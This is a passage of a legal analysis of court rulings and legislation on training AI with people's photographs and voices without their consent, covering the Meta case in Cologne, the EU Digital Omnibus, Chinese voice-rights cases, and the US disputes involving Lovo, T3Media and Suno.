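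The court had more difficulty with Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data. The judges were certain that Meta's dataset contained such data. They also cited a 2023 Court of Justice ruling that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies.

For users' posts about themselves, the judges applied the exception for data a person has manifestly made public. Like the Dutch authority in the Clearview case, they refused to apply it to posts about anyone else. A man who writes publicly about his own illness gives up this protection for himself, but he cannot give it up for his sister by writing about hers.

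That should have led to a ban on training with the sister's data. The judges avoided this by holding that the ban applies only once the third person asks for removal, at least if the company is not looking for sensitive data. They took this idea from a 2019 case about search engines, in which the Court of Justice held that an operator must apply Article 9 when somebody asks it to remove a result. They also argued that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in Europe, even though the EU wants to lead in AI and its lawmakers knew about web scraping when they passed the AI Act.

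The comparison with search engines is weak because the sister can't search Meta's training data. Anyone can search for their own name online, see the results and ask for their removal, which takes effect as soon as the operator acts. Even if the sister learned of the post, her request would probably come after the training, and the court admitted that data can be removed from a trained model only to a limited extent. Whether such a model itself contains personal data is a separate dispute.

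The argument from the AI Act is stronger but also doubtful. The lawmakers may have said nothing about sensitive data in generative AI because they considered training lawful, or because the Act leaves the GDPR unchanged. The judges were not sure either, and indicated that in a full trial they would consider asking the Court of Justice.

### Arguments about opting out

The main argument for an opt-out is that asking everyone for consent is impossible. Meta can write to its users, but it doesn't know who else is in their pictures, and the Cologne judges thought that companies could often hardly obtain consent with reasonable effort. Another argument is that a model trained only on volunteers' posts might not reflect the habits of other users. Meta also says it needs European material to adapt its AI to regional customs. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the court's dismissal of the case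 convincing.

The first argument holds for bystanders but not for account holders. Meta reached its users with a notice and an email about objecting, and it could have sent them the same message with a button for agreeing. Noyb argued in May 2025 that if only a tenth of Meta's roughly 400 million European users agreed, this would be plenty for learning European languages. Nobody has tested that figure, and volunteers might differ from everyone else. But Meta's present data is not a random sample of Europeans either, since it leaves out everyone who objected, has a private account or never posts.

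Critics say the opt-out puts the work on the wrong person. The consumer association argued that Meta's safeguards would have little effect, and told the court about individual users who had trouble with the form. Meta answered with a sworn statement that the form worked apart from the usual error rate, and the judges believed it. The judges conceded that an ordinary user can hardly judge the technical questions, but considered six weeks long enough because anyone in doubt could object. This is a fair answer for someone who read the email, but it doesn't help people without an account, whom Meta did not write to.

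The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining a user's personal data from two of their services. Meta puts Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set, but the court held that this is not combining because Meta does not link a person's Facebook data to their Instagram data. The judges acknowledged that some German legal scholars disagree.

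As a compromise, Meta could leave out bystanders' faces. It could skip photographs with several people in them or blur every face except the account holder's, though telling those faces apart would again require face recognition. Blurring all faces, as CommonPool's makers tried to, would avoid that problem but may not suit a company that also wants its AI to generate pictures. A company that needs recognisable faces could at least get them from people who have agreed.

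### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling some of this by changing the GDPR, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. An addition to Article 9 would allow some processing of sensitive data for AI, meant for cases where such data end up in a dataset incidentally. The Commission's draft also included an unconditional right for people to object to the use of their data for AI, which goes further than Article 21.

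In April 2026, Agence Europe (2026) reported that the member states' draft explicitly opposed Article 88c, going further than the EU's data protection bodies, which had accepted the idea if it came with safeguards. By September the draft mentioned legitimate interest for AI only in a recital. In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), industry groups complained that this did not give businesses enough certainty, but they welcomed the survival of the exception for "incidental and residual" sensitive data.

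The member states then changed course. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88bis. This text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many providers already rely on this basis, so the change would mainly end a legal dispute in their favour. The Council did keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

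Max Schrems, who founded noyb, calls the agreed text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would almost automatically outweigh people's rights, including those of people who have never been customers of an AI company. It also says that the Council's text merely refers to the existing right to object and adds no real safeguards. The claim about companies' interests may go too far. If the article still refers to Article 6(1)(f), companies can argue that the balancing test is settled, but a court could hold that it still applies. The claim about safeguards matters more for bystanders, since a general permission would remove their strongest current argument, that they could not have expected the training.

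None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described Parliament's political groups as still far apart in early October. The proposal also bears on the Cologne ruling, in which the judges held that Article 9 already allowed incidental training on sensitive data until somebody complained. If that were so, a new exception would hardly be necessary. Even if the Commission only wants to remove doubt, its proposal shows that the law is unclear.

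### YouTube's setting and the Bachchan lawsuit

YouTube also leaves the decision to the uploader, but its default is the opposite of Meta's. Since December 2024, uploaders have been able to let outside companies train AI on their videos. The setting is off by default, and uploaders can allow all companies or choose from a list. YouTube also requires the agreement of other rights holders, such as a record company whose song its copyright detection system finds in the video, but it has no similar requirement for the people who appear in it. The setting does not limit how Google, which owns YouTube, uses the videos for AI.

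This setting is better for uploaders than Meta's form because it is opt-in. It makes less difference to the wedding guest. If a friend films her dancing and turns the setting on, a developer can get permission from the friend and the owner of the music without anyone asking her.

The Bollywood actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan challenged this arrangement in the Delhi High Court in September 2025. They sued Google and others over AI-made videos that imitated them, some of them sexual, and demanded $450,000 in damages and a permanent ban on such use, according to a Reuters report on their court papers. They also asked for safeguards to keep videos uploaded to YouTube from being used to train other companies' AI, because they feared that models trained on the fakes would produce more of them. India has no statute on personality rights, but its courts protect celebrities against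 such exploitation. The court soon ordered the removal of 518 links and posts, and asked Google to respond in writing before a hearing in January 2026.

The Bachchans have a strong claim against the fakes. Their claim about training is harder to prove, since they would need to show that someone who uploaded such a video had turned the setting on and that a developer had then trained on the video. YouTube has warned uploaders that it can't control what outside companies do with the videos, so the proof would probably have to come from the developers. The Bachchans' fear is still reasonable, because the person most likely to upload a fake of them has no reason to refuse training on their behalf.

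## The Beijing voice actor case: recordings licensed without the speaker's agreement

An uploader who turns on YouTube's training setting may be permitting a use that the people in the video never agreed to. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a similar arrangement, in which every company had a contract. A voice actor, identified only as Yin, had recorded audio for a company that owned the copyright. The company licensed the audio to a software developer, which used it to make a synthetic copy of her voice. The court held that the copyright owner had no power to permit the copy without Yin's consent.

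### From an audiobook to an app

In May 2023, after a tip from a friend, Yin discovered her voice in many online audiobooks made by other people. She traced it to a text-to-speech product in an app that Global Times' *Court rules on China's first AI voice rights case* (2024) calls Magic Sound Workshop. Users typed in text, adjusted some settings, and heard it read in her voice.

A cultural media company in Beijing had commissioned Yin to make the recordings and owned the copyright in them. It later gave the audio to a software company under an agreement that let the software company use, copy and modify the data for its products, commercial or not, according to SLW's *China's Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case*. The software company built its synthetic voice from one of Yin's recordings and sold it on a cloud platform. A reseller ordered the voice for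 the app's operator, whose app fetched it from the software company and played it unaltered.

Yin sued all five companies.

| Company | Defence | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | It owned the recordings and had proper contracts | Pay damages jointly with the software company |
| Software company | It had permission, and nobody would recognise Yin | Pay damages and apologise |
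| App operator | It bought the voice in good faith | Apologise |
| Cloud platform | It only provided the platform | Nothing |
| Reseller | It neither made nor used the voice | Nothing |

Yin asked for 600,000 yuan, and the court awarded 250,000, about $34,500. It considered the price of similar products and how often people had played this one. It did not order anyone to stop using the voice, because the companies had already withdrawn it. Nobody appealed.

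Whether a company had to pay or apologise depended on fault and on what Yin had requested. According to a case summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the app operator owed no damages because it had paid a reasonable price and had reason to believe that the voice was properly licensed. It still had to apologise because it had infringed her rights. The media company was at fault but did not have to apologise, apparently because Yin had asked only the other two for an apology. A company that buys a cloned voice in good faith may therefore owe the speaker nothing for the time before she complains, leaving her to recover her loss from whoever made or licensed the clone.

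### What the copyright owner could not license

The court accepted that the media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but held that this did not give it the right to let others use Yin's voice in AI, which required her informed consent. The broad wording of the data agreement didn't help the software company, because the media company could not pass on a permission it had never had. Under this reasoning, the media company could still license the recordings as audiobooks, which is what Yin had agreed to make.

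The ruling rests on China's Civil Code. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) gives the text of three relevant articles:

- Article 1018 gives everyone the right to make, use and publicise their own likeness, and to let others do so. A likeness is an external image of a specific person, in a video, a drawing or any other medium, by which people can identify them.
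- Article 1019 forbids anyone else to make, use or publicise a likeness without the person's consent, unless another law allows it. It adds that someone who owns the rights in a picture of a person may not publish, copy, distribute, rent out or exhibit it without that person's consent.
- Article 1023 applies the protection of likeness to a person's voice, with the necessary changes.

In China, Article 1019 would normally require the wedding photographer to get her guest's agreement before putting the portrait online, and no Creative Commons licence could replace that agreement. Article 1023 extends the rule to sound, so the owner of a recording needs the speaker's consent to exploit the voice in it. Because Yin had consented to a recording, the dispute was about how far her consent went.

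The Code does not make voice a separate personality right. Wang Liming (2024), in *论声音权益的法律保护模式*, a study of how the law protects voices, describes it as a personal interest protected by borrowing the rules on likeness. He prefers this to the right of publicity, which he thinks protects only a voice's economic value. American voice actors who sued the AI company Lovo relied partly on that right. Wang also discusses an earlier Chengdu judgment in which a game developer had to pay 30,000 yuan for using an actor's recorded lines from a film or television drama without permission. In Yin's case, the court had to decide whether the protection also covered sentences she had never spoken.

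### Recognisable to whom

The court held that a speaker's voice rights extend to a synthetic voice if the public, or people in a relevant field, can connect it with the speaker by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The judges compared the synthetic voice with that of the voice actor, Yin, in court and found them highly consistent. The app operator argued that watermarks in synthetic speech cut its connection to any real person, but the court did not accept this because listeners could still tell that the voice was Yin's.

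In December 2024 a court in Chengdu dismissed a similar claim. The plaintiff was a professional voice actor who worked regularly for advertisers and audiobook producers but was not famous. He sued over "Meng Shuai", a synthetic voice in an app called Super Voice. His four voiceprint reports, which compare measurable features of two voices, put the similarity between 88.32% and 95.35%. The company's two reports put it at 65.36% and 63.46%.

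The judges listened to samples and heard some similarity, but gave the reports no weight. They then decided that the general public would not associate "Meng Shuai" with the plaintiff. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, objects that this test effectively requires a celebrity's fame, whereas Yin needed only to be recognisable to people in her field. The objection is strong because a voice actor earns a living from advertisers and producers who know the voice, and those clients might hire the synthetic version instead. In a later case about a parenting expert whose cloned voice advertised books, the Beijing Internet Court accepted recognition by a certain range of listeners as enough, according to the court's summaries in National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

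Marks & Clerk also criticise the Chengdu court for setting aside the actor's voiceprint reports, which they regard as objective evidence. This criticism is less convincing. The two sides' reports differed by more than 20 percentage points, so at least one set must have depended heavily on the method or the samples. A neutral expert could have helped with the comparison, but even a reliable score of 95% would not prove that the company had trained on the actor's recordings, which only the company's records could show.

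The company said it had synthesised a new voice from open-source or properly licensed data. The court did not make it disclose that data, although under a national standard from February 2024, AI companies should check their training material for infringement risks before they use it. The judges added that, without proof of infringement, the actor had to tolerate similar voices "within reasonable limits", which they did not define.

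This duty of tolerance makes sense when two people sound alike by chance, because an actor should not be able to stop a colleague from licensing his own voice. But it assumes the resemblance was a coincidence, which was the disputed fact in the Chengdu case. Yin could prove where her clone came from, because the software company had used only her voice and the contracts led back to the recording. The Chengdu actor had no such documents and no way to obtain them. Even with them he might have lost under the general-public test, but the court would have found it much harder to require him to tolerate the similarity.

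### Proof of what was in the training set

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has since endorsed the Beijing court's approach. In May 2025 it included Yin's case among its "typical cases" for the fifth anniversary of the Civil Code, and in June it added the case to a collection on personality rights online. Typical cases do not bind other judges as precedents do in American courts, but the Supreme People's Court uses them to show how it wants judges to decide.

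On 7 September 2026 China's top court issued its first rules for AI disputes, in 24 articles. China has no dedicated AI law, so the rules interpret existing statutes, including the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes the rules as consistent with Yin's case. Under Article 4, someone infringes a person's voice interests by using the voice as training material without consent and generating a recognisable synthetic voice that imitates its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style.

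Three weeks later an appeal court in Shanghai decided a case brought by a voice actor called Wang. In January 2025 a friend had told her that a company was apparently using her voice in an online promotion. The company admitted that its AI had made the audio but said it could not identify the training material because the employee responsible had left. Kankan News's *配音员声音被AI“偷”走* (2026) describes the forensic comparison of 28 measurements of the voices' resonances. In 24 of them the synthetic voice differed from Wang's by less than 10%.

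The judges reasoned that Wang had published her work on an open platform, where the company could have obtained it, and that ordinary listeners could connect the synthetic voice with her. The company controlled the training data, so it had to prove that its sources were lawful or that it had not used her voice. It proved neither and lost. In a commentary on the case, Judge Wu Dan of the same court explained that a speaker needs to show only that the company could plausibly have obtained her recordings and that the synthetic voice closely resembles hers before the burden of proof shifts to the company.

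The Chengdu actor would have had a much better chance under this rule. His work was already in advertisements and audiobooks, and the company would have had to produce its licences instead of just claiming to have them. An honest company can still defend itself by naming the person whose voice it licensed. A company without records will probably lose even if the resemblance is accidental, which seems fair when only the company could have kept those records.

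Wang had asked for 300,000 yuan but received 50,000. The court said that damages should normally be based on the fee the speaker would charge for a licence. If nobody can establish that fee, judges may consider how long and how widely the company used the voice, among other factors. The company had used Wang's voice to read out prompts for a short time, and she had little public following. Her modest fame therefore reduced her damages but did not defeat her claim, whereas the Chengdu actor's lack of fame had helped to defeat his.

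Employing a speaker does not amount to consent either, at least according to a court in Hangzhou. In a case People's Daily Online reported in November 2026, the court found that a company had used an AI version of a former employee's voice without that person's informed consent.

### Training that produces no recognisable voice

All of these speakers complained about a voice they could hear. The judgment in Yin's case depended on listeners being able to recognise her, and a claim under Article 4 of the new rules likewise requires both training and a recognisable result. A developer that mixed her recording with thousands of others and sold a voice that resembled no one would have a good defence under either, although Zhao Ruigang, who presided over the case, told Global Times in 2024 that AI companies should get a speaker's authorisation before training.

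Yin could reply that the recording itself was recognisable and that Article 1019 forbids copying a likeness as well as publishing it. On that reading, the infringement happens when the developer copies her recording, whatever the model later produces. The argument fits the text of the Code, but the court did not need to decide it in her case.

Data protection law offers another route. In a separate Beijing Internet Court case, a video blogger called Liao sued a company that had made the blogger's videos into templates for a face-swapping app. The templates kept the make-up, clothes and camera movements but showed other people's faces. The court rejected the claim over likeness because nobody would recognise Liao. But it ordered the company to apologise and pay compensation for emotional distress, because collecting the videos and processing the face in them without consent had breached Liao's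 rights over personal information. A speaker whose voice was used to train a large model but cannot be recognised in its output could make a similar argument.

The 2026 rules make that argument harder to apply to material that is already public. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that training on lawfully public personal information generally does not infringe if the developer stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. The developer still needs consent if the training has a major effect on the person's rights. In ordinary cases this amounts to an opt-out like Meta's, which people can't use if they don't know about the training.

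Whether the exemption applies will depend largely on what counts as lawfully public. An audiobook that Yin agreed to publish probably qualifies, so a developer could use it for a mixed model until she objected. The wedding guest may have a stronger case. If the photographer needed the guest's consent to post the portrait and never asked, she can argue that the picture was not lawfully public, so the exemption does not cover it. Courts have not settled whether a developer who finds such a picture online must check how it got there.

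The rules give copyright holders less certainty about training. Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, said the drafters left out whether unlicensed training on other people's works is lawful because they disagreed so much about it (Liu 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). If an AI's output resembles a work, the copyright holder can make the developer account for its training data, but no rule covers the training itself. If a developer cloned Yin's voice in the same way today, she could rely on Article 4. The media company that owned her recordings, if it too had refused permission, could not be sure that the training had infringed its copyright.

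## American publicity law: Lehrman v. Lovo and Maloney v. T3Media

The company that owned Yin's recordings had no power to license her voice. A copyright holder in the United States is often better placed, because federal copyright law takes priority over the state-law right of publicity. In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), two basketball players lost their challenge to the sale of photographs of themselves for this reason. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), two voice actors whose voices a company had cloned got little help from copyright law, even though they probably owned the copyright, and more from state law.

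### The championship photographs

Patrick Maloney and Tim Judge played for Catholic University, which won a national college championship in 2001. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) owned or controlled the copyright in photographs of the game and of the team with its trophy. From 2012, T3Media managed the NCAA's photo library and sold downloads to the public for $20 to $30 each. Buyers could use one copy as art but could not use an athlete's name or likeness to suggest an endorsement. The players sued T3Media in 2014 under California's right of publicity, on behalf of all the college athletes whose likenesses it had used without consent.

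The plaintiffs lost in the trial court, which also made them pay T3Media's legal fees, and again in the Ninth Circuit. Judge Milan Smith (2017), in *Maloney v. T3Media, Inc*, explained why copyright law preempted their claim.

### Preemption in two steps

Section 301 of the Copyright Act abolishes state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Lawyers call this preemption. To decide whether the Act preempts a claim, a court asks two questions:

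1. Does the claim concern something copyright covers, meaning an original work fixed in a lasting form, such as a photograph or a recording?
2. Is the right that the person asserts equivalent to one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights, such as copying, displaying or distributing the work? It is not equivalent if the claim needs some extra element that makes it different in kind.

The state claim fails if the answer to both questions is yes.

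The players contested only the first question. They argued that a person's likeness exists apart from any one picture, so a claim over a likeness is never about a copyrighted work. They relied on *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), which the same court had decided in favour of the people depicted. Abercrombie, a clothing company, had bought photographs of surfers at a 1965 championship in Hawaii and printed them in its catalogue with the surfers' names, without asking the surfers. Two pages later it offered T-shirts exactly like the ones they were wearing. The court let their publicity claims go ahead because they objected to Abercrombie's use of their names and likenesses, not to the publication of a photograph as such.

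Smith read *Downing* to mean that a publicity claim survives if someone uses a person's likeness on merchandise or in advertising without consent, but that copyright law preempts the claim if the likeness is part of a copyrighted artistic picture and "the work itself is being distributed for personal use". It made no difference that T3Media charged money, because copyright includes the right to sell copies. On the second question, the players had raised no argument in time, but he thought they would have lost anyway, since they could not point to any use of their likenesses apart from the display and sale of the photographs.

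Courts have made a similar distinction for voices. The singer Debra Laws lost her publicity claim after Sony licensed one of her recordings from its copyright owner and sampled it in a Jennifer Lopez song. Bette Midler won the right to sue over a Ford advertisement that imitated her voice. Another appeals court let a narrator's claim proceed after the National Football League reused his recordings in a television programme promoting a video game. The league owned the copyright, but the court found the programme close to an advertisement.

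Smith also objected on practical grounds that the players' theory would give everyone in a photograph "a de facto veto over the artist's rights". News organisations and picture agencies could hardly work under such a veto. This serious objection to a veto over every sale of a photograph has less force against a veto over particular uses. The law professor Jennifer Rothman wrote the day after the decision, in *Copyright Law Blocks Student-Athlete Suit over Sale of Game Photos* (2017), that the court had probably "vastly expanded the copyright preemption defense" without meaning to. Another law professor, Rebecca Tushnet, suggested in *Maloney v. T3Media, Inc., No.15-55630 (9th Cir. Apr. 5, 2017)* (2017) reading the decision as one about conflict preemption, under which a court asks whether a state right actually interferes with federal law. That reading would leave more room to treat different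 uses of a photograph differently.

### A licensed archive as training data

If a developer had licensed the NCAA's library to train an AI model, the players would again be objecting to the copying of photographs that the copyright holder had allowed, and the developer would not have put anyone's face in an advertisement. If each athlete could refuse, an archive covering seventy years of sport would be almost unusable.

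The developer might not even need the licence. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted an actor's publicity claim against a company that had sold pirated copies of his films. Copyright law may therefore also preempt a claim by a person whose photograph was copied by a web scraper, leaving only the photographer able to sue.

The players could answer that Smith wrote his rule for artistic works that people buy for themselves. A developer uses the photographs to build a commercial product, and neither distributes them nor enjoys them as art. Smith also relied on a definition from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which a company uses someone's identity for trade if it does so "in connection with services rendered by the user". A company that computed templates of the players' faces and sold a face recognition service would arguably meet that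 definition. A claim over the template would also leave the photographer's copyright intact.

The likely outcome therefore depends on what the developer does. *Maloney* probably protects a developer that only copies licensed photographs into a training set. The players have a better argument against face recognition, which the *Maloney* court did not consider. If a model generates new pictures of a player, the closest precedents are cases like Midler's, and the Ninth Circuit has also let college athletes sue over a video game that used their likenesses. Those cases involved advertising or merchandise, however, so the outcome is less clear for a picture that someone generates for private enjoyment.

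Section 301 preempts only state law, so Congress could avoid the problem by creating a federal right, as the NO FAKES Act would for digital replicas.

### Voices bought on Fiverr

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, each sold recordings to Lovo, a company that makes text-to-speech software, without knowing who the buyer was. Anonymous accounts approached Sage in October 2019 and Lehrman in May 2020 on Fiverr, a freelancing website. Both actors asked what the recordings were for. The buyer told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only, and promised Lehrman that his would be used only for academic research. Lovo paid Sage $400 and Lehrman $1,200.

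In July 2023 they heard a podcast with an artificial narrator that sounded exactly like Lehrman. They traced it to Lovo's software, which offered a clone of his voice under the name Kyle Snow and a clone of Sage's as Sally Coleman. Lovo told their lawyers that it had made both clones from the Fiverr recordings, had permission, and had since removed the clones. The actors say the clones remained available, and they sued in May 2024.

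Unlike Yin, the two actors probably owned the copyright in their recordings. Fiverr's terms normally transfer copyright to the buyer, but its voice-over clause grants only limited rights, and Lovo had not bought the extra packages that allow advertising and promotion. The case therefore tested how much copyright helps a speaker who owns it.

### The ruling of July 2025

Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true, so he decided which claims could succeed, not whether Lovo was liable.

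| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York's publicity statute | Goes ahead | A recognisable clone can count as the person's voice |
| New York consumer law | Goes ahead | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright, Sage's own recording | Goes ahead | Lovo played part of it in presentations to investors |
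| Copyright, training | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The actors had not explained how training works |
| Copyright, the clones | Dismissed | Imitating a voice does not copy a recording |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were mainly a service, not a brand |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Dismissed | They repeated the contract claim, or New York's publicity statute displaced them |

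The copyright claim over the clones failed because copyright in a sound recording covers only the sounds fixed in it, not an imitation of them. Lovo's software made new sentences with the pitch, timbre and rhythm of the actors' voices, and the actors did not allege that it reproduced their recordings. Oetken concluded that they were in effect asking for copyright in "their voices qua voices", and that a voice is too abstract for copyright, which protects particular expressions. The same rule applies to human impersonators, and Oetken saw no reason to treat a machine differently. He left open what would happen if a clone recreated a protected recording exactly.

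New York's publicity statute forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that because legislators added protection for digital replicas of dead people in 2021, they must have meant to exclude replicas of the living. The judge rejected this argument because New York's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a person's portrait, so legislators had no need to mention living people. The invented names Lovo gave the voice clones did not defeat the claim. The statute's one-year time limit did not defeat it either, for now, because the software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices.

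Oetken addressed preemption in a footnote, because Lovo had raised it only in passing. He thought that New York's statute is not preempted because it protects a person's identity and not just property in a particular picture. The players in *Maloney* had made a similar argument and lost. Oetken's result still seems right under either approach, because Lovo was not distributing the actors' recordings.

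It is less certain how much the actors could recover under that statute. Tushnet, in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, reads New York's cases to mean that selling a product containing someone's likeness is not in itself a use for trade. On that reading, the statute covers Lovo's advertisements and tutorials but not the clones it sold to subscribers, which probably caused most of the harm. The judge was not clear on this point.

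### The training claim and the bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025 with a fuller account of training. Their lawyers summarise it in Pollock Cohen's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025):

1. Lovo trained a general model on a large set of recordings, including theirs, to learn the patterns of human speech.
2. It turned the recordings into spectrograms, images that show how the energy at each frequency changes over time.
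3. A neural network learned to connect written text with the features of a voice.
4. Lovo trained a separate network for each clone. Either a second network tried to tell the clone from the real actor, and the clone improved until it could fool it, or Lovo adjusted the clone until the actor's real recordings became as probable as possible.

The plaintiffs allege that Lovo copied each recording hundreds of thousands of times, and did so again whenever it updated a voice. They had no access to Lovo's systems, so they based much of this on published descriptions of similar software. Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) calls the allegations speculation.

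Lovo's main argument was that making spectrograms of the recordings infringed nothing, because copyright in a sound recording covers actual sounds and a spectrogram is a chart of them. The actors compared the conversion to turning an analogue recording into a digital file, which does not remove its protection. The comparison is fairly good because software can turn a spectrogram back into sound that closely resembles the original. Lovo also said that the spectrograms captured only features that the judge had called unprotected, such as pitch and tone. But a spectrogram of a whole recording also preserves the actor's performance of the script, including the timing of every word.

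Lovo's other defence was fair use. It argued that the actors had never meant their recordings for AI training, so training gave them a new purpose, and that scripts for internal use had no market to damage. This argument would turn Lovo's own assurances into a defence, because the further a company departs from what it promised a speaker, the newer its purpose looks. The actors answered that both the recordings and the clones served to produce commercial voice-overs, and that customers could now use the clones instead of hiring them. Copyright law usually considers damage to the market for the particular recordings, whereas the actors' argument mostly describes damage to their trade.

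No court has ruled on these arguments. Briefing ended on 31 October 2025 with Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), and the judge set a hearing for 16 June 2026. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and the judge paused the case on 28 May. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, so the company evidently valued the actors' claims at little or nothing.

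The pause leaves open whether training on a recording infringes its copyright, and whether fair use would excuse it. The judge also did not have to decide whether New York's publicity statute restricts training that produces no recognisable voice. It probably doesn't, since the plaintiff must be recognisable. If Lovo kept the cloned voices, whoever buys its assets in the bankruptcy might acquire them. Pay by Touch's bankruptcy raised a similar worry in Illinois.

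### Extending publicity rights or limiting copyright

Some scholars want publicity law to cover training itself. In *The Right of Publicity*, Jason Schultz (2023) proposes using the right against face recognition companies. In most states a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her identity without her consent, gained an advantage from it and injured her. Schultz argues that a face recognition company uses a person's identity when it trains on her photograph, links her face to her name, or displays her picture as a search result. Each search would also use the identity of everyone in the database, because the software compares the unknown face with all of them.

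Publicity cases have usually involved something the public could see, whereas the public does not see a training set. Schultz replies that using photographs to teach software to recognise someone is no different from a company using them to teach its security guards. He also cites cases in which no face appeared. Vanna White, a game show host, won a ruling against Samsung over a robot dressed and posed like her, and a racing driver won one over an advertisement that showed only his distinctive car. On this view, a face template can count as a use of identity because it singles out one person.

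The argument is more convincing for linking and displaying faces than for training. Clearview sells the ability to identify particular people, whereas a company that trains on the wedding guest's photograph and then deletes it gains almost nothing from her identity. Schultz partly answers this objection by comparing face databases to sets of trading cards, where each card makes the whole set more valuable. But a claim worth a fraction of a cent would help only in a very large class action. The proposal's strength also depends on state law. Schultz counts New York among the states with a broad idea of trade, while Tushnet reads its law narrowly. In the western states, a company that trained on licensed photographs would rely on *Maloney*.

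Rothman has a different concern, that copyright may come to cover people. A digital replica consists of code and images, so someone might claim copyright in it. Metaphysic, a visual effects company whose clients include Tom Hanks, has applied to register a replica of its founder and suggested doing the same for its clients to help them keep control of their identities. But an owner can sell a copyright, and the buyer could then control a convincing version of a living person. Lawmakers are also using copyright as the model for new laws on replicas. Rothman argues that this model does not fit, because copyright exists to encourage people to create works, and people's likenesses exist without that encouragement.

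She wants lawmakers either to redesign copyright so that it protects the people captured in works, or to keep it strictly away from personal identity. Oetken took the second approach when he refused to recognise copyright in a voice. He was similarly concerned about trademarks, which owners can also transfer. Jacques Cousteau had assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business.

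Both proposals would give depicted people more control, but lawmakers who extended publicity law to training, as Schultz suggests, would also need to restrict transfers of publicity rights, as Rothman recommends. If people could sell those rights outright, a stock photo agency could put the sale into its standard model release. A developer could then buy both the copyright licence and the depicted person's permission from the agency without ever contacting her.

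### Identity claims in 2026

Musicians Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle filed a proposed class action against the AI music company Suno in federal court in Boston on 31 August 2026. The complaint contains no copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. The musicians object that when a user types an artist's name, Suno produces a song, a description and a cover image that evoke the artist. They also accuse Suno of capturing and storing voiceprints. They make 17 claims under the publicity laws of various states and territories (Bland, 2026, *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians' Identities*).

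The large record companies had already sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024 for copying recordings they owned or controlled. Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* notes that the companies made no publicity claim. The two sets of plaintiffs could want different outcomes. A record company might be satisfied with a paid licence for training, and under the reasoning in Laws's case a singer could find it hard to challenge that licence through publicity law. Isbell and the others have a better chance if they challenge what Suno does with their names and voices, although the suit would then test the legality of training less directly.

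Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). Reviewers routinely do this, and a musician has no right to stop others from playing in a similar style. But the argument applies poorly to the voiceprint claim, because storing measurements of someone's voice does not describe anything to anyone. To win on that claim, the musicians will have to show that Suno computed such measurements.

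*16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that by 30 November the judge had denied Suno's request to dismiss the case, and The Chicks and 15 others had joined the suit. The case can therefore continue, but a denial is not a finding that Suno broke the law. Judges sometimes deny such requests only because the plaintiffs have filed a new complaint, so the denial is weak evidence about how the free speech argument will fare.

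In Chicago, journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have filed nine lawsuits that are more directly about training. The defendants include Apple, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The plaintiffs, among them the journalist Carol Marin, say the companies collected recordings of their voices to train AI without telling them or asking for consent. They rely on the Illinois biometric law and on publicity and consumer law. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) reported in August that the cases were before seven judges and that Apple had asked for one judge to hear them all.

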